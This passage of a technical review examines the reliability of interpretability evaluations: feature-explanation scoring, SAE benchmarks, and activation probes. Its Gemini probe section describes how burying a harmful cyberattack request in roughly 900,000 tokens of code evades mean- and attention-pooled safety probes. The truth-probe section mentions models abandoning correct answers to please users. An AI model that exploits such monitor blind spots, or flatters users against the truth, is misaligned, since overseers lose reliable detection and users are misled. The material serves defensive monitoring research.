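Language models don't necessarily use these shortcuts. Chen redrew the marks so that their number and position no longer differed between the two kinds of excerpt. The counting rule fell to 49.9%, but the score of one of the original language models, Llama-3.1-70B, changed by only −0.1 points (95% interval −0.5 to 0.3). The evidence is less reassuring for a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was 24 points less likely to accept an activating excerpt if the central token had no mark, although such excerpts may simply be harder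 to judge.

Chen also built new 64-token excerpts, cut so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere. On these, Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, scored 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with explanations shuffled between features, so its predictions clearly depended on the explanations. It scored higher, 0.478, on the old excerpts, but a separate experiment indicated that this was because they were shorter, not because the strongest activation was in the center.

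The shortcuts may also leave rankings intact. Jev's scores on the old and new excerpts had a rank correlation of 0.73 across 49 features, and a preregistered test didn't show that the position cue had reordered the features. The test result is weak evidence, because the same test missed a position cue in all 200 trials when Chen planted one for half of the features.

Scoring more excerpts from the same software would not remove the cues, since every excerpt would contain them. Chen recommends cutting excerpts at random positions, giving both kinds of excerpt the same distribution of marks, and reporting the within-excerpt part of simulation scores. Papers should also report each score alongside the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation. *SAEBench*, which also uses detection, shows its excerpts without marks, so the counting rule cannot be used there.

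### A new draw and a different ranking

Repeating the evaluation would not expose a cue that is present in every run, because the cue raises the score every time, but repetition does expose a different fault. Van der Ben and colleagues measured that fault by changing one part of the procedure at a time. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with about 250 features per experiment. Besides simulation, detection and fuzzing, they measured purity, which is high if the feature's strongest activations all fit the description.

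For each change, they calculated an intraclass correlation. Earlier this measured how similar two prompts from one template are; here it measures how similar two scores of one feature are. It is 1 if every feature keeps its score and about 0 if the scores reveal no lasting differences between features. Each cell gives the result for Pythia, then for Apertus:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
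|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of activating examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Model that writes the explanation | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase of the explanation | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording an explanation hardly changes most scores, but drawing new examples from the same corpus changes them almost completely. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a detection score would have to be averaged over about 19 draws for a Pythia feature, and about 53 for an Apertus feature, to reach a reliability of 0.8. The formula cannot be used for simulation scores because the estimated reliability of one draw is not above zero.

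This makes the scores unreliable for selecting features. On simulation, detection and purity, the ten highest-scoring features from one draw overlapped with the ten from another about as much as two random selections would. Comparing the wording of the explanations would not have revealed the problem, because the wording stayed similar even when the scores changed a lot.

Low agreement between corpora is harder to interpret, since a feature for programming syntax should score differently on code and on Wikipedia. But the top ten features also overlapped less than expected by chance between the Pile and C4, both general text collections. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement is sampling noise.

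They also warn against using these scores to compare SAE designs. They estimate that the random draw accounts for 59% of the variance in Pythia's simulation scores and the design for less than 7%. These shares probably overstate the draw's effect on such comparisons, because averaging over 250 features cancels most of the random variation from their separate draws.

Changing the corpus can shift the scores of all the features together, and averaging over features doesn't remove that shift. Across four corpora, Pythia's average simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705, while its average detection score ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688. The designs also ranked differently on different measures. A comparison therefore needs to use the same corpus for every design, and a claim that one design is better in general needs evidence from several corpora and measures.

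Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with new draws before interpreting a score, and treating an intraclass correlation below 0.5 as poor. Their estimates are approximate. They used one scoring model and one layer of each language model, and they did not test every combination of conditions.

### Human ratings beyond the top images

Human evaluation has the same problem when judges see only the strongest examples. In the usual study of vision models, people look at the images that most activate a neuron and rate how well a description fits them. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that this measures only recall. A useless description such as "object" would be rated highly because it fits every top image.

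They instead estimated the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the described concept over all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Having three people label every image would cost about $600 per explanation. A small random sample is cheaper but usually misses a rare concept. If the concept occurs in 0.1% of images, a random sample of 90 has a 91% chance of containing no examples of it.

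Their solution is importance sampling, which shows people the most informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. The correlation is the average of h(x), the product of the standardised activation and the standardised concept label for image x. If p(x) is the chance of drawing an image at random and q(x) is the chance actually used, then

E_p[h(x)] = E_q[h(x) × p(x) / q(x)]

An image that is 20 times as likely to appear as under random sampling therefore counts one twentieth as much. The ideal q is proportional to the size of h, which nobody knows before collecting the labels. Oikarinen and colleagues approximated it with SigLIP, a model that estimates whether an image matches a description. Their approximation reached the same accuracy with about one thirtieth as many labels.

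Raters also make mistakes, and about 13% of their labels were wrong. If 10 of 10,000 images contain the concept, one rater would correctly mark about 9 images and wrongly mark about 1,300. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used Bayes' rule to combine the ratings with a prior probability. With a prior of 1%, two independent "yes" ratings raise the probability that the concept is present to only 31%. Using SigLIP's estimate as the prior for each image reduced the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five.

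Oikarinen and colleagues tested five explanation methods on 100 neurons in each of two vision models, using 90 images and two raters per image, for $720 in total. Linear Explanations, which fits the whole range of activations, had the highest average correlation, at 0.195. CLIP-Dissect followed at 0.160. Two methods that use large language models, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, scored 0.125 and 0.120. The researchers suggest that these two did worse partly because they use only the most activating images and produce descriptions that are too specific.

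The ranking needs some caution because Oikarinen and a co-author developed the two leading methods, and the winning version of Linear Explanations uses SigLIP, which also guided the sampling and supplied the prior. That version still came first on both vision models when every image had the same prior, but by margins not much larger than the standard errors. The ranking is also based only on neurons from late layers of image classifiers. Oikarinen and colleagues expect methods based on language models to do better on SAE features, which more often have a single meaning that the strongest examples can reveal.

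## Benchmarks for sparse autoencoders built on few datasets

Researchers who change how they train an SAE want to know whether the whole dictionary improved, and explanation scores are only one way to judge that. *SAEBench* is the standard collection of tests for this purpose. It runs texts through a language model, passes the activations from one layer through a trained SAE, and computes eight scores. Its designers wanted the tests to take no more than one to two hours per SAE. Many of the tests also need labelled texts, and reliable labels exist for only a small share of the concepts an SAE might contain. Four of the scores therefore rest on few datasets:

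- Sparse probing finds the k features whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a property, such as being in French, and trains a classifier on those features alone. It uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, covering professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on biased texts, for example about male professors and female nurses only, and measures how much of the bias disappears after ablating the features most associated with gender. It uses two datasets, with four pairs of classes from each.
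- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a probe for each of several classes, ablates the features that matter most to one class, and checks whether only that class's probe gets worse. It uses five professions from one dataset and five product categories from another.
- RAVEL copies feature values from one entity to another, such as from Tokyo to Paris, and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French. It uses two kinds of entity, cities and Nobel laureates, with three attributes each.

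SCR is a share of the possible improvement on a balanced test set:

SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_unbiased − A_biased)

If a biased classifier is 60% accurate, a classifier trained without the bias is 90% accurate, and ablation raises the biased classifier's accuracy to 66%, SCR is the 6-point gain divided by the 30-point gap, or 0.2. TPP is the drop in accuracy of the targeted class's probe minus the average drop of the other classes' probes.

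### Scoring the same SAE five times

David Chanin, who also worked on the benchmark, audited it in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). The audit covered these four scores, the benchmark's test of feature explanations, and a newer version of sparse probing with 113 datasets. Chanin first took one SAE, with about 65,000 features and trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and scored it five times with different random seeds. Because the SAE stayed the same, all the variation in its scores comes from the measurement.

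If s is the standard deviation over the five runs, the scores of two SAEs, each tested once, must differ by at least

t × s√2 ≈ 3.93s

to be significant at the 5% level. The √2 allows for noise in both scores, and t is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of s.

| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, 1 feature | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
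| Probing, 113 datasets, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Probing, 5 datasets, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Probing, 5 datasets, 5 features | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Feature explanations | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 features ablated | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features ablated | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is large relative to the score. With 10 features ablated, which Chanin treats as the standard setting, the average score is 0.025 and the formula gives a smallest reliable difference of 0.039, so a single run could not reliably distinguish this SAE from one that scores zero. With 50 features ablated, averaging five runs of each SAE would lower the smallest reliable difference from 0.083 to about 0.031.

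The overall RAVEL score averages two parts, whether the edit changes the target attribute and whether it leaves the other attributes alone. Each part varies by almost 0.02 between runs, but the average varies by only 0.001, so the errors in the two parts must nearly cancel. Runs that produce stronger edits apparently also produce more side effects.

All five runs used the same datasets, so the thresholds account for noise in measuring an SAE on those datasets, but not for how much its score would change with other professions, products or cities.

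### Scores that fall during training

Chanin next trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at regular intervals. Two were Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of several sizes at once. The other two were BatchTopK SAEs, which keep a fixed average number of features active per token. Most scores rose during training, but SCR and TPP fell for all four SAEs when the test ablated 50 or more features.

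Ablations this large are unusual. *SAEBench* ablates 20 features for its main results and reports that its comparisons between designs no longer hold at 500. But SCR also fell for both BatchTopK SAEs at 10 and 20 ablated features.

Chanin takes the falling scores as a clear sign that the measure is bad. The scores could also be correct, since training rewards an SAE for accurate and sparse reconstruction, not for keeping concepts separate. *SAEBench* found that larger dictionaries usually reconstruct activations better but separate concepts worse. Deciding between these explanations requires SAEs whose quality is known.

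### A synthetic model with known features

SynthSAEBench, which Chanin developed with Adrià Garriga-Alonso, replaces the language model's activations with artificial ones. To make each activation, it selects some of its 16,384 feature directions, gives each a random strength, and adds them up. Many of the features form trees in which a child can be active only when its parent is, as "poodle" implies "dog". An SAE trains only on the sums, but the researcher knows which directions went into them.

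Chanin used this data to train 35 SAEs of five designs, each with 4,096 features. To measure their true quality, Chanin paired each SAE's directions one-to-one with true directions and averaged the cosine similarities, so a perfect match would score 1. Chanin then correlated this quality with artificial versions of three of the scores.

Sparse probing did well on tasks involving features that the SAEs had room to learn, where its rank correlation with true quality was between 0.48 and 0.87. But it did not separate good SAEs from better ones. With 16 features, almost every SAE was more than 99% accurate at detecting single features, even though true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

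SCR's correlation with SAE quality was 0.65 with 10 features ablated and −0.64 with 500, so better SAEs tended to score worse when 500 were ablated. Even with 10 features, a perfect dictionary built from the true directions scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. These results make it more likely that SCR scores fell in the training experiment because the measure is flawed.

The evidence on TPP is less consistent. Its correlation with true quality was −0.03 with 10 features and 0.60 with 500, although the TPP score with 500 features had fallen during training. On a second measure of quality, which checks whether features switch on at the right times, the correlation with 500 features was −0.49. Chanin recommends avoiding both SCR and TPP.

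SCR's correlation with quality also ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed how often the artificial features were active or how much their strength varied. Each variation had only five trained SAEs, too few for even a correlation of 0.90 to be significant at the 5% level, so these results add little to the main one.

In another test, Chanin took a real SAE and shuffled its decoder, the part that turns features back into activations, so that each feature was paired with a different feature's direction. The sparse probing score went from 0.858 to 0.857, and the 113-dataset version and the explanation score also hardly changed. RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and SCR and TPP fell to about zero. Probing depends only on when features are active, so adding datasets would not help it detect a broken decoder. If SCR and TPP are excluded, RAVEL is the only audited score that detects this fault.

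### Seven scores out of 34

Researchers usually compare SAEs that differ in one setting. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE, each with three random seeds. The versions differed only in the number of dictionary sizes trained at each step. The variance of each score came from the version, the training seed, and fluctuations during training. In simulations with pure noise, the version accounted for more than 20% of the variance in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials.

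The version accounted for more than 20% of the variance in only seven of 34 scores. Three of these measure reconstruction, and one is the share of features that are ever active. The other three are overall RAVEL and probing on 113 datasets with one feature and with five. The version accounted for 9% of the variance in SCR and 10% in TPP, each with 10 features ablated.

A score may fail this test because the four versions are about equally good at what it measures. The versions did differ in some respects, since their ranking on reconstruction error was the same for all three seeds. On nine scores, a different version came first for each seed, but choosing winners at random would give this result 38% of the time on any one score.

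Larger differences between SAEs are easier to detect. The average rank correlation between pairs of scores was 0.44 among the four SAEs with different designs, compared with 0.08 among the similar ones. The benchmark's best-known result is that Matryoshka SAEs do best on five of eight scores despite slightly worse reconstruction. Two of those five scores are SCR and TPP, so the case for Matryoshka SAEs rests mainly on RAVEL, sparse probing, and a score for feature absorption, which Chanin did not audit. Absorption occurs when, for example, a feature for words starting with S does not activate on some of those words because more specific features activate instead.

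### What 113 datasets can show

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected the 113 datasets for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. The tasks range from identifying front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. Probing was more reliable on this collection, and Chanin recommends using more datasets. But the comparison changed other things as well, so the improvement may not be due to the number of datasets alone.

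The five original datasets supply 35 tasks and the 113 datasets supply one each, so the number of tasks only about tripled. If every task added independent noise of the same size, the standard deviation would fall by a factor of √(113 / 35), or about 1.8. With five features, it fell from 0.003 to 0.002, roughly as expected.

With one feature, the standard deviation fell from 0.009 to 0.001, a factor of about nine. Even if the 35 tasks were equivalent to only five independent ones, the extra tasks would explain a factor of only √(113 / 5), or 4.8. The rest could come from changes to the probe or from chance, since a standard deviation estimated from five runs is imprecise. The improvement also varied between SAEs. For one trained on Llama-3.1-8B, the standard deviation with one feature was 0.003 on both sets.

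The probing procedure changed in at least two ways. The newer version adds a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero, with its size chosen for each task by cross-validation. In their original experiments, Kantamneni and colleagues read the activations only at the last token, whereas *SAEBench* averages features over up to 128 tokens. To separate the effects, researchers would have to run both procedures on both sets of tasks.

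The main reason to use more datasets is that a ranking of SAEs should hold for concepts outside the test. Rescoring one SAE on the same datasets cannot test this, but the Matryoshka experiment provides a hint. With one feature, the training seed accounted for 71% of the variance in the 35-task score but only 8% in the 113-dataset score. A retrained SAE may gain or lose a good feature for one profession by luck, which matters less in an average over more tasks. This comparison has the same confound, since the two scores also came from different procedures.

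### SAE probes against strong baselines

A reliable score can rank SAEs without showing that any of them is useful. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested whether probes trained on SAE features outperform probes trained on the activations those features come from. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one.

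For each dataset, they trained five kinds of ordinary probe on the activations of Gemma-2-9B and chose the one with the best validation score. They recorded its score on separate test examples, so that picking the best of several probes would not inflate the result. They then added SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the selection.

An SAE probe was selected on 14 of the 113 datasets, but average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no overall advantage when training examples were scarce, one class was much more common than the other, or some labels were wrong, although the researchers had expected SAEs to help in these conditions. They also compared eight SAE designs. Newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

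Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the dataset may have been one of the few that favour SAEs, or that the baseline may have been too weak. In their own tests, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token. When the SAE probes could use each feature's maximum over the whole text, as in the earlier work, they won on 19.6%. When the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, through a learned weighting of its tokens, the figure fell to 8.7%.

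A larger set of tasks would have helped with the first problem but not the second. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes several promising results for SAEs that disappeared once the researchers found a stronger baseline.

Some of the 113 datasets are also flawed. In one, probes must distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's, and a feature that responds mainly to punctuation reaches an AUC of 0.82 because ChatGPT's texts more often end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. The researchers noticed this with the help of SAE features, but found that an ordinary probe could also have revealed it.

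### Performance outside the training distribution

If SAE features correspond to real concepts, probes built on a few of them might pick up fewer accidental patterns and so work better on unfamiliar inputs. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on eight datasets with altered test examples, such as translations or changed names. Ordinary logistic regression generally did better than the SAE probes. In one task, a feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after translation into French. The feature did not activate on the French phrase, so testing on more English sentences would not have revealed the problem.

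In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks (wordings meant to get past a model's safeguards). The shifted test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks. These included harmless requests that look harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous-sounding text into capitals.

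Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect on both familiar and shifted prompts. A single SAE feature could not fit the training set. About 20 features fitted it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did clearly worse on the shifted ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse on shifted prompts, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. This is one task on one family of models, but testing only on familiar prompts would have hidden the SAE's main weakness here.

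Results for images are more favourable to SAEs in places. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained classifiers on ImageNet photographs, using either a vision model's original output or SAE features computed from it. They then tested the classifiers on four other collections with ImageNet's labels. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the SAE features gained or lost:

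| Vision model | New photographs | Sketches | Difficult photographs | Artistic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | +0.5 | +1.2 | +3.6 | −8.8 |
| CLIP | +2.4 | +0.3 | −2.5 | −1.8 |
| ResNet | −2.2 | −3.4 | −2.4 | −4.1 |

Olson and colleagues conclude that SAEs improve generalisation, but SAE features did better in only five of the 12 comparisons and scored 1.4 points lower on average. CLIP's gain on new photographs is barely larger than its 2.2-point gain on ordinary ImageNet images, so it reflects a better classifier more than better generalisation. The clearest support for their conclusion is DINOv2's gain on difficult photographs. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have improved the baselines, a concern Kantamneni and colleagues also raise about earlier SAE results. The image classifiers could use the whole SAE dictionary, so the experiments did not test whether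 a few features are enough.

### Similar scores from different features

Two SAEs can get similar scores on a benchmark and still contain different features. Paulo and Belrose, cited by Chanin, found that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds share only about 30% of their features.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. An SAE has one direction for detecting a feature and another for writing it back into the activations. They counted a feature as shared if both directions matched those of the same feature in the 500-million-token SAE, each with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

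| Gemma-2-2B SAE | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| ReLU (the original design) | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |

SAEs trained on far fewer tokens came close to the 500-million-token results on reconstruction and sparse probing, and explanation scores sometimes got worse with more data. But most BatchTopK features in the smaller runs had no close match in the reference SAE, even where the benchmark showed little difference between those runs and the reference.

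The 0.7 threshold is strict. At 5 million tokens, both directions of 66.6% of BatchTopK features matched the same counterpart, but usually with a similarity below the threshold. The shared percentages may still be higher than they would be for independent runs. Two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs began from the same random weights. The figures also don't show how much two SAEs trained on 500 million tokens would share.

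SAEs trained with different seeds can carry the same information but divide it into features differently. Ghosh and colleagues cite evidence that features that change with the seed tend to lie in groups that together cover the same part of the activation space. The shared information may be enough for reconstruction, but a researcher who claims that a model has a particular feature needs to check whether it reappears when the SAE is retrained.

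## Probes tested on short prompts and used on long ones

Ordinary probes performed better relative to SAE probes when they used activations from the whole text instead of only its last token. How a probe combines activations across tokens can therefore change a comparison even on short texts, and on long texts it can determine whether the probe works at all.

### From many readings to one score

A probe gives every token a reading. For a linear probe this is w·x_j, where x_j holds the activations at token j and w is a list of learned weights. The probe then turns its n readings into one score and compares the score with a threshold. The simplest rule is the mean:

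score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

An attention probe uses a weighted mean instead. It learns a second list of weights, q, and counts each token in proportion to e^(q·x_j), so tokens that look relevant count for more. Other probes take the maximum reading in the text.

In an invented example, a harmful request is 50 tokens long and each of its tokens has a reading of +4. All other tokens have a reading of −1, and the probe raises an alarm if the score is above 0. The attention probe gives a +4 token about 148 (e⁵) times the weight of a −1 token. The last column is for a harmless text in which one stray token has a reading of +4.

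| Rule | Request in a text of 100 tokens | Same request in 900,000 tokens | Harmless text of 900,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.50 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Attention | 3.97 | −0.96 | −1.00 |
| Maximum | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Moving average, then maximum | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.50 |
| Mean of each 10-token window, then maximum | 4.00 | 4.00 | −0.50 |

The mean misses the request in texts longer than 250 tokens, where the request makes up less than a fifth of the text. Attention also fails, but only beyond about 30,000 tokens, because the small weights of the ordinary tokens add up. Lowering the threshold for the mean would hardly help, because the request raises the mean by only 0.0003 in the long text, and the means of two harmless texts probably differ by more than that.

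The maximum has the opposite problem. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of a reading above the threshold, the chance of a false alarm in a text of n tokens is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

If a probe has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly flagging each token, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 0.01% in a text of 100 tokens and 59% in a text of 900,000. To keep it at 1% in the longer text, the chance per token would have to be about one in 90 million. In practice, neighbouring tokens tend to have similar readings, so the true figure may well be lower than 59%, but it still grows with length.

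The last two rules are compromises. The moving average in the table gives half its weight to the latest token, a quarter to the one before, and so on, so one stray token can still trigger it. A ten-token window reduces the stray token's effect on the score without reducing that of the 50-token request.

No rule is best for all texts. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), the three best rules were the mean, attention and another weighted mean, while using only the last token consistently worked poorly. The maximum nearly matched the best three on one dataset, perhaps because particular words there indicated high stakes.

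### The length test on Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran the comparison on a large scale. Their probes use the activations of the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on only 3,175 examples, none of them long.

The short attacks in the test had fewer than 10,000 tokens. For the long attacks, the researchers placed a harmful request at the start or end of a large body of code, or just before its last part. They built harmless long prompts similarly from ordinary coding requests, and these averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

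| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Linear, moving average, then maximum | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% | 21.93% |
| Maximum in training and in use | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
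| Attention within 10-token windows, then maximum | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 9.74% | 4.76% | 1.72% | 2.53% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |

The results follow the same pattern as the invented example. Both kinds of mean miss nearly all long attacks, and a plain maximum catches them but raises many false alarms. Kramár and colleagues write at one point that attention overtriggers on long inputs, but in their results it raised no false alarms on ordinary long prompts and instead missed attacks.

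Three probes did well on both counts. One computes an attention-weighted mean within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest of these means. The second came from AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at a variant of the maximum. These two were trained only on short prompts. The third is the ordinary attention probe with long prompts added to its training data. Adding them removed the failure but made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the accelerators' memory.

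Chance can't explain the attention probe's failure. An appendix lists 1,718 long attacks in the test set, but nearly all the published percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 231, which suggests they were computed on only 231 attacks. Even with that smaller sample, the 95% Wilson interval for the probe's 87.88% miss rate runs from 83% to 91%. The sample is too small to rank the good designs, however, since the window probe would have missed 7 attacks and the AlphaEvolve design 11. The researchers also chose to highlight the window design after seeing test results, so its figures may be slightly too favorable.

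A test on short prompts would have given little warning. On short attacks, the attention probe did better than the probe that used a maximum throughout. On a group of public datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues' collection, mostly from news and ethics, the attention probe was practically tied for first place, with a median AUC of 0.983 against 0.979 for the window design. The training and test texts in those datasets are of the same kind.

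Classifiers that are not probes can also miss more attacks when prompts are long. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small language model prompted to judge each request, missed 11.37% of short attacks and 55.41% of long ones. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.58% of short attacks and 6.06% of long ones.

### How the weighted score hid the failure

The last column of the table combines nine error rates. Two are false alarms on ordinary traffic, one for short prompts and one for long. Two more are false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The other five are rates of missed attacks, and only one of these concerns long prompts. The combined score is a weighted average:

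error = Σ wᵢ × errorᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The paper gives weights of 50 for ordinary traffic, 2 for the security questions and 5 for missed attacks, but its published totals fit a weight of 2 for missed attacks, which makes the weights add up to 114. With that weight, a probe that missed every long attack would add only 2 / 114, or 1.75 percentage points, to its error, the same as a 4% false-alarm rate on ordinary long prompts.

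So the attention probe's 87.88% contributes only 1.5 points to its error of 3.53%. That error is lower than that of the probe that used a maximum throughout, which missed almost no long attacks but raised too many false alarms. With the stated weight of 5, the attention probe's error would have been about 7.3%.

Kramár and colleagues had earlier given missed attacks a fifth of that weight. The attention probe they selected under the earlier weights missed 92.21% of long attacks but scored 0.94%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which missed 13.42%. The researchers changed the weights because probes were missing so many attacks.

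Weighting ordinary traffic heavily makes sense because false alarms can far outnumber attacks. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces about 100 false alarms for every attack. A score with such weights can help developers choose a threshold, but readers can learn little from it about any one kind of attack, so they need the separate rates that the paper also reports.

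Kramár and colleagues also used this score to choose which version of each probe to report. They trained every design with 100 random seeds and kept the seed with the lowest weighted error on validation data. They then tested it on other prompts, which keeps the selection from biasing the reported error downward. Selecting the seed this way lowered the test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points compared with the median seed, but by 0.3 points or less for half of the designs. The choice of design mattered more. With the median seed, the error was 6.4% for the mean-pooled linear probe and 2.7% for the best design.

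However, the validation data contained no long prompts, so a seed could be selected even if its probe did poorly on them. For one window design with 20 attention heads, the selected seed had a test error of 4.5%, while the best of the 100 seeds had 2.2%. Some of that gap is due to chance, but validation data with long prompts might have led to a better choice.

### Truth probes on unfamiliar statements

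A probe can fail when the content changes, even if every text is short. Researchers have trained many probes on true and false statements, hoping to detect truth in general. In 2024, Levinstein and Herrmann reported that an early set of these probes failed on negated versions of the statements, as Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) recount in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*.

Poulis and colleagues looked for the cause by training a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of this form. But on statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC of about 0, which means they ranked almost every false statement above almost every true one. Guessing would have given an AUC of 0.5.

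A simple model shows how this can happen. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the probe's reading is

t × (g + s × h)

where g is the strength of a signal that tracks truth in both kinds of statement, and h the strength of one that reverses under negation. Plain statements reveal only the sum, g + h. On negated statements the reading becomes t × (g − h), which has the wrong sign whenever h is larger than g.

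Poulis and colleagues measured two signals related to truth, one that reverses when a statement is negated and a general one that does not. At layer 7, the reversing signal explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general signal about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about a third. In the middle layers the general signal became the stronger one, so probes trained on plain statements also worked on negated ones. An early-layer probe might instead detect, for example, whether a city and a country belong together. This matches truth in plain statements but not in negated ones, so testing the probe on more plain statements about other cities would not reveal the difference.

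*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion and proposes that transfer to negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. According to Poulis and colleagues, the paper found strong transfer across simple logical changes but weaker transfer to question-answering benchmarks.

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) tested probes on more varied material. The probes transferred among three sets of factual questions but failed across less similar tasks. The paper concludes that language models have separate truth directions for different tasks rather than a universal one.

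Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) dispute this inference in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for each of five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. Each probe had an AUC above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the others. But on two kinds of lying, the probes' AUC was about 0.55, little better than chance. In one, the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other, the prompt asks for dishonest statements, so a true statement violates the user's expectation and the dataset counts it as a lie.

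The second result is partly due to how the labels are defined, since a probe that tracked factual truth perfectly would get every label in that dataset wrong. The first result is a more serious problem for using a truth probe as a lie detector.

A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them, so a shared direction exists even though probes trained on one domain often fail to find it. Ying and colleagues cross-validated this probe on new examples from the same domains. The result therefore doesn't show that the probe would detect a kind of lie missing from its training data.

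They also found that transfer between domains is almost perfectly predictable from a measure of similarity between two probes, a and b:

similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

where Σ is the covariance of the activations on the test texts. This accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The formula is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on those texts, so its success is not very surprising. But it does show that two probes can look unrelated by ordinary cosine similarity and still agree on the texts that matter.

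Further training of the language model can also make a probe perform worse. Ying and colleagues trained probes on factual, logical, fictional and definitional statements and tested them on lies told to please a user. The AUC was 0.74 in the original versions of two Llama models but 0.62 and 0.59 in the versions trained for chat.

More varied training data seems to help. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that probes trained on word definitions, which cover many topics, transferred better than probes trained on city locations. A researcher who tested each probe only on its own dataset could easily miss this advantage.

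### Circuits and features on long inputs

There is far less evidence for circuits and features than for probes. IOI prompts are a sentence long, and the usual tests of feature explanations use excerpts of 32 or 64 tokens. Researchers have also applied the main recent method for tracing circuits mostly to short prompts.

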